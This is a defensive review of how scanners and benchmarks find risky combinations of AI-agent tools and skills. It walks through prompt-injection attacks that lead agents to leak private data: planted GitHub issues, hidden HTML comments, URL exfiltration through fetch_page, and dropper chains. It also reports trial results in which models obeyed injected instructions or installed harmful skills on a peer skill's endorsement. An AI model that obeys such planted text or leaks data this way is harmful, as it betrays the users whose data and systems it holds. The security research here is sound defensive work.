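The Ben-Gurion team's scan of 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories produced 59 findings in 43 skills. Three outside analysts, each with three years of experience in AI security, rated the findings separately and then discussed the two they disagreed on. They confirmed 53 of the 59, a precision of 89.8%.

Gandhi and colleagues counted 41 distinct vulnerabilities among the 53 findings, since some findings described the same flaw. They built a working attack for each one. Of the vulnerabilities, 21 let an outsider control the code or commands that the agent ran, eight let an attacker bypass a required approval, and five let outside text become standing instructions for later sessions. None of the skills was malicious, and the analysts rated 41 of the 53 findings as low severity, 11 as medium and one as high.

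This result is strong because high precision is harder to achieve when few items have a problem, and here the scanner flagged fewer than 3% of the skills. A working attack is also better evidence than an annotator's opinion. However, the analysts started from the scanner's reports, so they knew what it had flagged, whereas Xiong and Zhang's annotators had no such information. People may be more likely to agree with a plausible report of a problem than to identify the same problem themselves.

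Precision also doesn't measure what the scanner missed. In the manual check of 52 skills, the scanner had found eight of the nine problems, but with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The check also left out all 52 repositories where the scanner had no confirmed findings, which are natural places to look for problems it cannot detect.

The field audit used Kimi K3 as the scanner's language model, while the benchmark tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 89.8% precision and 95.9% recall therefore come from different versions of the scanner, so a buyer can't assume that either version achieves both.

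### What the rates mean when few tools are bad

Suppose a company scans 1,000 tools, of which 20 (an assumed 2%) are bad. If ClawHub's language-model scanner performed as it did in Xiong and Zhang's test, it would find 61.06% of the bad tools, or about 12, and wrongly flag 18.72% of the 980 acceptable ones. Only about 6% of its roughly 196 flags would be correct.

The same scanner had a precision of 67% in the ClawHub test, where about 39% of the skills deserved a flag. The other scanners can be compared in the same way:

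| Scanner, with rates from | Bad tools found (of 20) | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, ClawHub | 12 | 196 | 6% |
| Static analysis, ClawHub | 4 | 50 | 9% |
| VirusTotal, ClawHub | 5 | 157 | 3% |
| Cisco MCP scanner, offline | 3 | 163 | 2% |
| Word-based classifier, unseen collections | 19 | 631 | 3% |
| Ben-Gurion scanner, SkillTrustBench subset | 19 | 61 | 32% |

The tests used different labels, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not rank the products. In the Cisco row, the scanner performs at chance, so the tools it flags are no more likely to be bad than tools picked at random. Even at the Ben-Gurion scanner's excellent benchmark rates, two out of three flags would be false alarms. A scanner that found all 20 bad tools would need a false-positive rate of about 2% for half of its flags to be correct.

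The language-model scanner can still save reviewers time with a precision of 6%. At ten minutes per tool, reading the 196 flagged tools would take about 33 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000, but the company would miss eight bad tools among the 804 that the scanner passed. A clean result lowers the chance that a tool is bad from 2% to about 1%, which may be good enough for a tool that reads public web pages but not for one that can email customers' records to anyone.

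## How acceptable tools become dangerous together

Every method described so far examines one tool or skill at a time. A reviewer could judge all six of the support agent's tools correctly and still miss that a stranger could use the agent to steal customer records, because the theft takes two or three tools used together.

### Why approving each tool does not approve the set

Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two skills from different authors. A backup skill copies the user's private keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared cache folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service when it prepares a support request, on the assumption that the folder holds only diagnostic files. Both skills are useful, but if the agent uses the backup skill and then the debugging skill, it publishes the user's credentials. An attacker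 may be able to cause this without altering either skill, by getting the agent to read a web page that tells it to make a backup and then prepare a support request.

An agent can combine the capabilities of all its tools. Suppose a company approves a file-reading tool in March and a messaging tool in April. Its agent can then send files to people, although nobody considered whether it should. Users may also install skills from different authors months apart, so nobody may have reviewed the whole set.

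The agent also carries data between tools. A tool's output becomes part of the model's input, and the model can copy any of it into its next call, so two tools can become connected during a run even though no code links them.

A list of effective permissions doesn't show this, because it lists single actions. It shows that the agent can look up a customer and that it can send an email, but not that it can email what it looked up. The manual review's question about the worst a single call can do doesn't help either. The worst that read_reviews can do in one call is return text written by a stranger, which matters only if the agent can also access data worth stealing and send it out.

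### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data to them. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

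Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", names 17 commercial products in which this attack had worked by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. But a vendor can only do this for its own product, and MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources. Willison is also suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction until one version gets through. Reviewers therefore have good reason to examine the combination of tools rather than rely on the model or a filter to recognise every attack.

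One tool can supply more than one part. A tool that reads email gives the agent private data and exposes the agent to untrusted content, because anyone can send the user an email. If the same tool can also send email, it supplies all three parts by itself.

### How a public issue exposed private code

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that its researchers demonstrated using GitHub's official MCP server. They set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, so an attacker could file one containing instructions for an agent.

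The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions, read the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request was in the public repository, so anyone could read it. It revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

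A reviewer could reasonably have approved every tool in this chain, since reading issues, reading one's own code and opening pull requests are ordinary reasons to connect an agent to GitHub. Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

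This was a demonstration on the researchers' own account, and later models may resist such instructions more often. The same combination was still exploitable a year later. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports on GitLost, an attack that the company Noma Security discovered in GitHub's new Agentic Workflows, which run an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. In Noma's example, assigning an issue started an agent that read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, so an instruction planted in a public issue could make it post private data in its public reply.

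GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, had already warned of this kind of route, saying that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. The company runs the agent in a container and restricts its internet access with a firewall, but the firewall is little help against this because posting comments on GitHub is part of the agent's job.

Attackers have also tried this outside demonstrations. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used agents from several vendors. One attacker put the instruction in an HTML comment, which people don't see when they read the issue in a browser but the model reads in the raw text. Microsoft advises treating a workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, tools that read files, or a way to communicate with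 the outside. This rule is stricter than Willison's because any one of these is enough.

### Combinations that destroy data or install programs

The trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who wants to cause damage needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can delete or overwrite something. A reviewer who searched only for the trifecta would miss this combination because it doesn't require a way to send data out.

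Some combinations of skills can be destructive without an attacker. Gandhi and colleagues look for target hand-offs, in which one skill produces a list and another acts on everything on it. For example, one skill might list customers who have not ordered for six months, and another might close any account it receives. Both may work as intended, but together they would close the account of someone who orders once a year. In a decision hand-off, one skill gives a verdict, such as "approved", and another acts on it without checking, even though the first skill's author may have meant it as a suggestion.

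Another combination lets an agent download a program and run it. One skill can reach the internet, another can write files and a third can start programs. Security specialists call malware that works this way a dropper. This combination is particularly serious because the downloaded program is not limited to what the agent's tools can do. It can do anything that the account and the sandbox allow.

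### Counting the routes through six tools

The support agent gives a small example of how to find the trifecta. This count covers the six tools as the company first listed them, before the manual review narrowed search_customers and send_email.

Six tools form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, few enough for a patient reviewer to check one by one. The 41 default tools of GitHub's server form 820 pairs and 10,660 groups of three. Invariant Labs (2025), announcing a method called toxic flow analysis, argues that a reviewer must consider every combination of tools, of any size (the power set). Six tools have 64 such combinations, including the empty one, and 41 tools have about 2.2 trillion.

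Capability labels avoid listing them all. The reviewer labels each tool once:

- fetch_page and read_reviews bring in untrusted content, because strangers write web pages and reviews.
- search_customers and read_file give access to private data.
- send_email and post_message are outbound, because they can deliver data to people who should not have it.

A route consists of one tool with each label, in that order. For example, an attacker could post a review telling the agent to look up customers and email their details to a certain address. That route runs from read_reviews to search_customers to send_email. With two tools for each label, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. If the company requires approval for send_email and post_message, all eight have to wait for a person, so the agent seems to have no unattended route left.

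But one label is missing, because fetch_page appears only to read but can also send data out. To get a page, the agent has to send a request containing the page's URL. A planted instruction could tell the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site and to put a customer's name and email address at the end of the URL. The page doesn't have to exist, because the attacker can read the details in the site's request log. As Willison points out, any tool that makes a web request can leak data this way, including one that only loads an image.

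With fetch_page also labelled as outbound, there are three ways out and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 routes:

| Labels | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound | Routes | Routes that need no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first assigned | 2 tools | 2 tools | 2 tools | 8 | 0 |
| With fetch_page also outbound | 2 tools | 2 tools | 3 tools | 12 | 4 |

The last column assumes that the company requires approval for send_email and post_message. The four remaining routes all end with fetch_page:

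1. fetch_page, search_customers, fetch_page
2. fetch_page, read_file, fetch_page
3. read_reviews, search_customers, fetch_page
4. read_reviews, read_file, fetch_page

A program can do this counting just as easily for ninety tools. The person added the missing label, which changed the number of unattended routes from none to four. The program could not have found the mistake by counting more carefully, because its count of eight was correct for the labels it had.

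When labelling a tool, it therefore helps to ask whether a stranger could have written any part of what it returns, and whether any part of a call, including the address it goes to, could reach someone outside. Applying these questions strictly would add more sources here, because customers may have typed some of the text in their own records, and support tickets bring strangers' text to the agent without a tool call. The count of 12 excludes both.

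A route shows that an attack is possible, but the agent might not carry it out. Some routes may also be harmless in practice, for example if everyone in the chat channel already has access to the customer records.

### A forerunner on Android phones

Security researchers faced a similar problem with phone apps. Android enforces permissions separately for each app, but apps can exchange data. Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues explain in *COVERT* that malicious apps can therefore combine their permissions, or trick a vulnerable app into doing something they are not allowed to do themselves. According to UC Irvine's page on *COVERT*, the tool extracts a formal model of each app from its code, then analyses the models together to decide whether a group of apps is safe to install on the same phone. A later tool, MR-Droid, examined 13 million pairs of apps.

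In 1988, Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two systems that each have a security property called non-interference can produce a combined system that lacks it. Non-interference requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders can observe.

Agents are harder to analyse than Android apps because their tools may declare no connections to each other. Android apps communicate through the operating system, which uses the connections they declare, so an analyst can examine those connections in advance. An agent's model makes the connections during the run. The three methods below deal with this problem in different ways.

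### Forbidden sets of capability labels

The simplest method looks only at which capabilities the agent has in total and ignores the connections. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this, called SkillReact. It uses eight labels: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables, starting programs, using credentials and reading system information. A skill gets a label if its code or instructions match a text pattern for that capability.

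SkillReact then looks for ten forbidden sets of labels:

| Pattern | Capabilities needed | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send data | Theft of files |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, send data | Theft of passwords and keys |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, send data | Theft of protected files |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | Running programs with rights found on the machine |
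| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | An outsider running commands |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | Leaving a program behind for later use |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, send data, start programs | Moving on to other machines |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, send data | Theft of settings and secrets |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send data | Reporting on the machine to an attacker |
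| Dropper | Send data, write files, start programs | Downloading and running a program |

For two skills A and B and a forbidden set F, the test is:

F ⊆ Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B)

Here Cap(A) is the set of labels that skill A has. The pair matches if the two skills' labels together include everything in F. For example, a skill that only reads expense files and a skill that only sends messages are each acceptable alone, but together they match data exfiltration.

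Wang and colleagues applied the test to 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They excluded 869 that already matched a forbidden set on their own and formed 211,575 pairs from the other 651. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of the pairs, or 22.25%, but a person who checked a sample confirmed only about one in five pattern matches. Data exfiltration was among the risks flagged in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, because skills that read files and skills that use the network are very common.

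The researchers also propose a check that runs whenever a user installs a new skill. It combines the new skill's labels with those of all installed skills and looks for new forbidden sets. If it finds one, it blocks the installation when the match is critical, such as a dropper, and otherwise gives a warning. A second mode lists each installed skill that forms a forbidden pair with the new one, along with the text that led to each label. Both modes take less than a millisecond.

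The installation check warns only about new matches, so it can miss a tool that makes an existing risk worse. Suppose the support agent already has read_file and send_email, which together match data exfiltration. If the company adds fetch_page, the check allows the installation without a warning because the set already matched data exfiltration. Yet fetch_page adds a way for data to leave without approval. The second mode would list fetch_page with read_file, so a company using this method should run both modes.

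SkillReact would handle the missing label better than the reviewer did, because its patterns treat a web request as sending data over the network. But the patterns also match links in documentation, as in Xiong and Zhang's study, and a phrase such as "no API keys needed" can give a skill the credentials label. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the patterns averaged a kappa of only 0.17.

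SkillReact has no label for untrusted content. Its version of the lethal trifecta covers only access to private data and a way to send data out, and Wang and colleagues treat untrusted content as the way an attack arrives. The tool therefore can't distinguish an agent that reads only the company's own documents from one that reads strangers' reviews.

Their measurements also cover only pairs. This would matter a great deal for Willison's full trifecta, because ten of the support agent's 12 routes use three different tools, and a search of pairs would find only the two that use fetch_page at both ends. It matters less for the ten sets in the table, because each three-label set contains a forbidden two-label set. For instance, a dropper always matches the persistent backdoor pattern too.

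A pairwise count that excludes skills that already match a dangerous pattern on their own can also miss combinations. The debugging skill in Gandhi and colleagues' example reads files and uploads them, so it matches data exfiltration by itself and would be left out of the count. If a company accepts that skill because its uploads seem harmless, someone still needs to check what other skills might put in the folder it reads from.

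### Flow graphs of tool calls

The steps of an attack have to happen in a certain order, which a set of labels doesn't capture. The agent has to read the attacker's instruction before following it, and read private data before sending it. Invariant Labs' toxic flow analysis accounts for this order by searching sequences of tool calls.

Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a method for finding dangerous combinations of tools. A program first builds a flow graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, recording how much each tool should be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether someone could use it to send data out. The program then looks for sequences that would break a security rule, such as reading untrusted content, accessing private data and then using a tool that can send data out, and gives each a score. It can combine information from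 the agent's configuration with records of what the agent does in use.

The support agent could make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences of three calls, including those that use a tool more than once. With the corrected labels, 12 of these sequences follow the dangerous order, the same 12 as before. A real attack might include other calls in between, such as listing a folder before opening a file in it.

Before the agent has run, a flow graph may add little to a count based on labels. A model can usually call any tool after any other, so the graph rules out very few sequences, and a missing label on fetch_page would hide the same four routes. Records of real runs add more because they show where data actually goes, but they leave out what the agent could do but hasn't yet done.

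Invariant Labs reports that an earlier version of its analyser found the GitHub vulnerability. This is good evidence that the approach can find a real problem, but it is a single case from the company that makes the tool. Neither announcement reports how often the method's warnings are right or how long a sequence it searches. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that regularly rates new techniques, placed the method in its "Assess" category in November 2025 and described it as still in its early stages (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2025).

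### Dependency graphs built from evidence

The Ben-Gurion scanner looks for evidence that two skills are connected before it reports a combination. Each skill is a point in a graph, and a link from one skill to another means that something the first produces can affect the second. The scanner builds and searches the graph in five steps:

1. It links skills that share a resource. If one skill writes a file that another reads, the scanner adds a link between them. It does the same for environment variables, and for a skill that calls another by name.
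2. It looks for hand-offs that involve no shared resource. A skill that returns a list of targets may link to a skill that changes whatever it receives, provided the two work on related things. A skill that returns a verdict may link to one whose code waits for a verdict.
3. It asks a language model to propose further links, such as one skill's output influencing another through the agent's conversation. The model has to name the two skills, choose one of the defined kinds of link and give a reason. The scanner marks these links as low-confidence.
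4. It applies seven rules to the graph. One looks for a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out. Others look for untrusted input that reaches a sensitive operation, and for the two kinds of hand-off described above.
5. A language model checks each suspected path. At every link, it must find evidence that one skill produces the value, that the next skill uses it, and that the agent can carry it across without the user choosing that value. As in the validation of single skills, the final action must also go beyond what the user authorised.

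A shared cache folder links the backup and debugging skills, but many combinations have no such visible connection. When Gandhi and colleagues scanned skills from popular GitHub repositories, they found a risky pair in which one skill retrieves old conversations and the other posts messages to Slack. The two shared no file or variable, and neither called the other, so the first two steps produced no link. The language model proposed one because the agent could read a private conversation and then post it.

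In a test on 267 risky sets from SCR-Bench, a public collection of skills that cause harm together, the scanner found 99.2% of the sets when it used the model's proposals and 146, or 54.7%, when it didn't. Without the proposals, it found none of the 117 sets in which the problem was confusion about authorisation, for example when one skill wrongly treats another's statement as permission to act. Such statements are often in ordinary prose, where a search for shared files or return values won't find them.

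The support agent had a combination of tools that the resource links would miss. Before the manual review, search_customers copied every result to a log, and send_email could attach any file. An attacker could steal customers' records by having the agent email the log, without any call to search_customers. The scanner's first step matches file names that appear in the code, but the agent supplies send_email's file name during the run, so only the language model could propose a link between the two tools.

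The scanner cannot trace code that a skill downloads or assembles during a run, so such code can also hide a link between two skills. If the installed skills do not all fit in the language model's input, the model checks only the new skill and those that seem most relevant to it, so it may miss a link between two other skills.

The path rules search chains of up to six links, or seven skills, so they would miss a chain of eight skills. For each rule and each pair of end points, the scanner also keeps at most one path that includes the new skill and one that doesn't, preferring the shortest. If the language model rejects the short path, the scanner doesn't separately check a longer path between the same two skills, even if the longer path would work.

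SkillReact's installation check has no limit on chain length, because it uses all the labels together without tracing a path. As a result, it can't show how the data would travel, or whether it could. In practice, a very long chain may be less of a worry than a short one, since each extra step gives the agent another chance to fail or to ignore the attacker.

A chain can also be spread over time. The skill that retrieves old conversations can bring back an instruction that the agent read weeks earlier, in a session that had no access to private data. A reviewer who checks only the tools in the later session would find no untrusted content. Stored conversations, notes and other memory therefore need the untrusted label too if strangers' text can get into them.

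## How far reports of risky combinations can be trusted

The search methods described so far give very different impressions of how common risky combinations are. SkillReact flagged 47,075 pairs among 651 skills, while the Ben-Gurion scanner found two risky pairs among 1,587. SkillReact counts any pair whose labels together match a forbidden set, whereas the Ben-Gurion team counted only pairs for which it had evidence of a path and had made an attack work.

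### Checking SkillReact's matches

SkillReact flagged 47,075 of the 211,575 pairs (22.25%). Wang and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit, and they checked a sample of hits to estimate how many were real. A hit is one pair matching one forbidden set. A pair can produce several hits because some forbidden sets contain others, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits in total.

The sample contained 20 hits for each of the ten forbidden sets, 200 in all. The labelling had three steps:

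1. Two language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged each hit separately. Both received the instructions of the two skills, their labels and the text that had triggered those labels.
2. Each model chose one of four verdicts. "Valid" meant that the skills really had the capabilities and that the harm was plausible. "False positive" meant that at least one label was wrong, for example because it came from a passing mention in the documentation. "Benign by context" meant that the capabilities were real but no plausible use of the two skills would lead to the harm. The fourth verdict was "unclear".
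3. A person examined all 200 hits, with both models' verdicts and reasons on the screen, and made the final decision.

The person judged 39 of the 200 sampled hits valid. The valid share ranged from 5% for reverse shells to 45% for privilege escalation. The overall share was 18.2% (95% interval 11% to 27%) when weighted by how common each forbidden set is. Data exfiltration accounts for 42.7% of all hits, and only 2 of its 20 sampled hits were valid. One more valid hit in that sample would have raised the overall share to about 20%.

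Data exfiltration probably did badly because of the label for reading files. Agreement with a language model's labels was barely above chance for reading files (a kappa of 0.03) but much better for sending data (0.50).

The two models agreed on 159 hits, calling 16 valid and 143 not valid, and the person never overruled them. Of the other 41, the person judged 23 valid and 18 not valid. The lack of reversals would be stronger support for the models if the person had not already read their verdicts, because someone who sees two explanations that agree may accept them without looking for a third view. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had only one human auditor, so they could not measure whether two people would agree.

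The number of valid hits depends heavily on who judges them. Claude alone would have counted 21, and GPT-5.5 alone would have counted 52. A security team that copies this procedure should have the human judge record a verdict before seeing the models' answers.

### From hits to pairs

If 18.2% of all 78,878 hits are valid, there are about 14,400 valid hits. The number of dangerous pairs may be lower, because one pair can account for several hits.

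Wang and colleagues estimate the number of risky pairs by multiplying the 22.25% of pairs that SkillReact flagged by 18.2%, which gives 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs. This assumes that the hits from any one pair are either all valid or all invalid. The researchers did not test this assumption, because they labeled a sample of individual hits rather than every hit for each pair. If real risks tend to occur in pairs with several hits, the true share of risky pairs could be below 4.05%.

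Even without that assumption, at most 14,400 pairs, or 6.78% of the total, can be risky, because there are 14,400 valid hits and every risky pair has at least one. This limit is only as accurate as the 18.2% estimate.

These percentages also leave out the 869 skills that matched a forbidden set by themselves. A user's real collection would probably include some of them.

### Whether models act on a combination

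A valid report of a risky combination means only that harm is plausible. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would issue the harmful commands. Three Claude models did so in 17 of 81 trials that used abstract descriptions of two capabilities. All 17 cases followed direct or indirect requests, and none occurred in the 27 trials with an injected instruction.

The researchers then used the text of real skills. They chose 13 pairs that matched the dropper pattern, all including the same popular Apple Notes skill, and directly asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to download and run a script. It issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the script in 36.

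A stricter rerun tested each model in nine trials, using three of the pairs. Haiku issued both commands every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The researchers recorded which commands the models issued, but not whether a program ran.

These results could suggest that the pairs are dangerous with Haiku. A control experiment shows why that conclusion would be premature. The researchers sent the same request to six models from other companies and changed only the skills in the prompt:

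| Skills in the prompt | Trials in which the model complied (of 18) |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| The Apple Notes skill | 12 |
| The partner skill | 11 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| The dropper pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, so the dropper pair did not make these models more likely to comply. Compliance depended on the explicit request and the model that received it. The control did not include Haiku, but it gives good reason to read Haiku's 39 out of 39 as a measure of how readily it complies with explicit requests.

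The control does not show that the pair is harmless. A dropper pair is supposed to be dangerous because it gives an agent capabilities it would otherwise lack. In the Claude trials, the agent could run shell commands whichever skills it had. In the control, the models had no tools and only wrote replies, so neither experiment could measure what the pair adds. A better test would use an agent that can reach the network and start programs only through the two skills, and then remove one of the skills.

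### SCR-Bench, a test with one skill removed

SCR-Bench, a public set of test cases from *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026), makes this kind of comparison. It has three parts, each covering a different way one skill can affect another.

The first part contains 150 pairs of skills in which one skill finds something and the other acts on it, for example by changing access rights or controlling a device. The agent works with mock files, services and logs. A trial counts as harmful only if the second skill makes a change that affects the target the first skill found. Merely describing a risky action does not count.

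With only the finding skill, none of the nine models caused harm. With only the acting skill, they did so in 1.4% of trials on average. With both skills and an ordinary description of the task, the average rose to 33.6%. The differences between models are large:

| Model | Acting skill only | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
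| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

This is much better evidence that combining skills can cause harm, because the harm almost disappears when either skill is missing. The same pair can also be dangerous with one model and not with another. Adding the finding skill did not increase harm for the two Claude models. A newer model is not always safer, since GPT-5.5 caused harm far more often than GPT-5.4.

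The second part tests misplaced trust by having a skill that reviews other skills endorse a harmful one before the agent decides whether to install it. Five models installed the harmful skill in an average of 1.1% of trials without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. With the endorsement, Opus 4.6 installed it least often, in 25.2% of trials, while the other four each installed it in more than 96%.

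The third part uses 118 decisions in areas such as finance and privacy to test whether an agent mistakes advice for permission. Ten models approved risky requests in 15.7% of trials after reading unrelated text, and in 34.0% after an advisory skill gave an assessment that sounded like authorisation but was not. However, an ordinary description of the task, without an advisory skill, also raised approvals to 27.0%.

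Xie and colleagues also tested an advisory skill that reported only plain findings, using the 52 cases that met a stricter standard. The approval rate was 18.4% with that skill and 35.1% with the task description alone. So much of the increase in this part seems to come from relevant context in general, and would occur without a second skill.

### The Ben-Gurion scanner on constructed sets

Gandhi and colleagues adapted SCR-Bench to test whether their scanner could recognise risky combinations without running them. They used 668 risky sets of skills and 657 harmless ones. Most of the harmless sets were control versions of the benchmark's own cases. Another 100 were pairs of skills from unrelated cases, and ten were pairs of ordinary skills from Anthropic's public repository.

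They compared the scanner with SkillsGuard, a scanner that searches for text patterns and can also ask a language model to rate the risk, and with a language model that read each set as a whole:

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Gurion scanner | 99.6% | 1.4% | 98.7% |
| SkillsGuard, model rating, low threshold | 99.3% | 32.6% | 75.6% |
| SkillsGuard, model rating, high threshold | 74.7% | 8.5% | 89.9% |
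| SkillsGuard, text patterns | 82.5% | 10.8% | 88.6% |
| Language model alone | 98.4% | 55.1% | 64.5% |

The language model alone found almost every risky set, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The Ben-Gurion scanner did far better than the alternatives at the difficult part, recognising when two skills with worrying capabilities have no harmful connection.

About half of the test sets were risky, so the scanner's precision would be lower in ordinary use, where risky sets are rarer. If only one set in 100 were risky and the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 42%. The researchers also note that SCR-Bench was the only public benchmark with labelled combinations, so the result depends on one collection of skills that people designed to interact. The scanner's rules for target and decision hand-offs describe mechanisms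 very similar to those in the benchmark, so it may do worse on unfamiliar cases.

In the ablation, which used 267 of the risky sets and 218 harmless ones, the rules alone caught 54.7% of the risky sets and flagged none of the harmless ones. Adding the language model's proposed links raised recall to 99.2% and the false-positive rate to 7.0%. Validation then lowered the false-positive rate to 2.4% and recall to 95.4%.

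At 95.4%, the scanner misses about 12 of the 267 risky sets. In the larger test, which included the same 267, it missed only three sets in total. Results evidently vary between runs or settings, so a buyer should not expect exactly 99.6%, even on this benchmark.

### Two combinations among popular skills

Gandhi and colleagues also searched for combinations among the 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories. They checked each skill as if a user were about to add it to all the others. Three analysts reviewed the combinations that passed validation, and the researchers confirmed two by attacking them in a sandbox.

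The first is the pair of skills mentioned earlier, one that retrieves old conversations and one that posts to Slack. The researchers created a stored conversation in which the agent had read a GitHub issue with a hidden instruction. The conversation also contained a private pricing decision and a fake billing key. An attack succeeded if the agent later followed the instruction and issued an unauthorised Slack request.

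The second pair consists of a skill that monitors news feeds and one that diagnoses connection problems. The diagnostic skill sends its access token to the address it is testing. An attacker can put their own address in a published feed item and persuade the agent to test that address. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a fake token reached the attacker's server.

| Combination | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
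|---|---|---|
| Old conversations and Slack | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| News feeds and connection diagnosis | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

GPT-5.2-Codex detected the planted instruction and reported it to the user in all ten failed attacks on the first pair. The samples are small, and the agents could run shell commands without approval. But even the lowest rate is too high for a company that runs an agent hundreds of times a day, because an attacker can leave the instruction in place and wait for a run in which it works.

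The scanner flagged none of the four skills when it checked skills individually. All four seem to have been written in good faith, but deliberately built chains can also pass scanners that examine one skill at a time.

### How many MCP tools could be part of a theft

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers to find those that could perform one of the three steps of a lethal-trifecta attack. A language model examined the tools' descriptions, and three people checked its answers. The paper classed 5,666 tools (46%) as potentially useful for at least one step.

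The researchers then tried to run each of these tools through an agent to see whether it could perform the step. They confirmed 1,062, or 8.7% of the total. Part of the difference arises because descriptions can overstate what a tool does, but some tools were also hard to test. About 30% of the servers required access tokens for services that were hard to sign up for, and others needed software that was costly to set up. Some of the unconfirmed tools may therefore be dangerous in a company that has them working.

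Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Two tools could do all three. Choosing one tool for each step would give about 37.6 million possible chains, so counting capabilities quickly becomes useless for estimating the number of real dangers.

Zhao and colleagues built ten of these chains from popular servers and attacked each one ten times, using the coding agent Cursor with automatic execution. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded, and the success rate for individual chains ranged from zero to eight out of ten. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it failed because these tools have so little to do with each other that it was hard to lead the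 model from one to the next.

They also tested one chain, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, with seven models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. All of these models are now old. The attack texts used only three styles, so zero leaks does not show that a model would resist an attacker who keeps trying new wording.

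### Why one method reports thousands and another reports two

The difference comes largely from whether a scanner requires evidence of a path between the two skills.

Suppose one skill reads expense files and another looks up the weather for a city. SkillReact correctly labels the first as reading files and the second as sending data over the network, so it reports possible data exfiltration. A scanner that requires a path from the files to the network would also check what the weather skill can send. If that skill accepts only a city from a fixed list, the agent cannot use it to send the expenses, so the scanner would report nothing.

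*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, KnotScryer, that also looks for paths. It links two skills only if the second accepts the type of output the first produces, the agent can see that output, the agent can supply the second skill's input, and the files contain evidence for the connection. It then searches for chains that carry private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation.

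Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and it reported 612 chains. In one example, a skill reads issues on the code platform GitLab and another installs and runs software projects. A stranger's instruction in a public issue could make the agent run the stranger's program.

The numbers are easier to compare as rates:

| Count | Skills | Possible pairs | Reported | Per million pairs |
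|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReact, all flagged pairs | 651 | 211,575 | 47,075 | 222,500 |
| SkillReact, estimated real pairs | 651 | 211,575 | about 8,600 | 40,500 |
| KnotScryer, reported chains | 13,598 | 92.4 million | 612 | 7 |
| Ben-Gurion scanner, confirmed pairs | 1,587 | 1.26 million | 2 | 2 |

The rates are rough, because the collections differ and some of KnotScryer's chains may contain more than two skills. But the two methods that require a path give rates of the same order of magnitude, thousands of times lower than SkillReact's. The human audit narrows that gap only slightly. It required the auditor to judge the harm plausible, which is a much easier condition to meet than evidence for every link.

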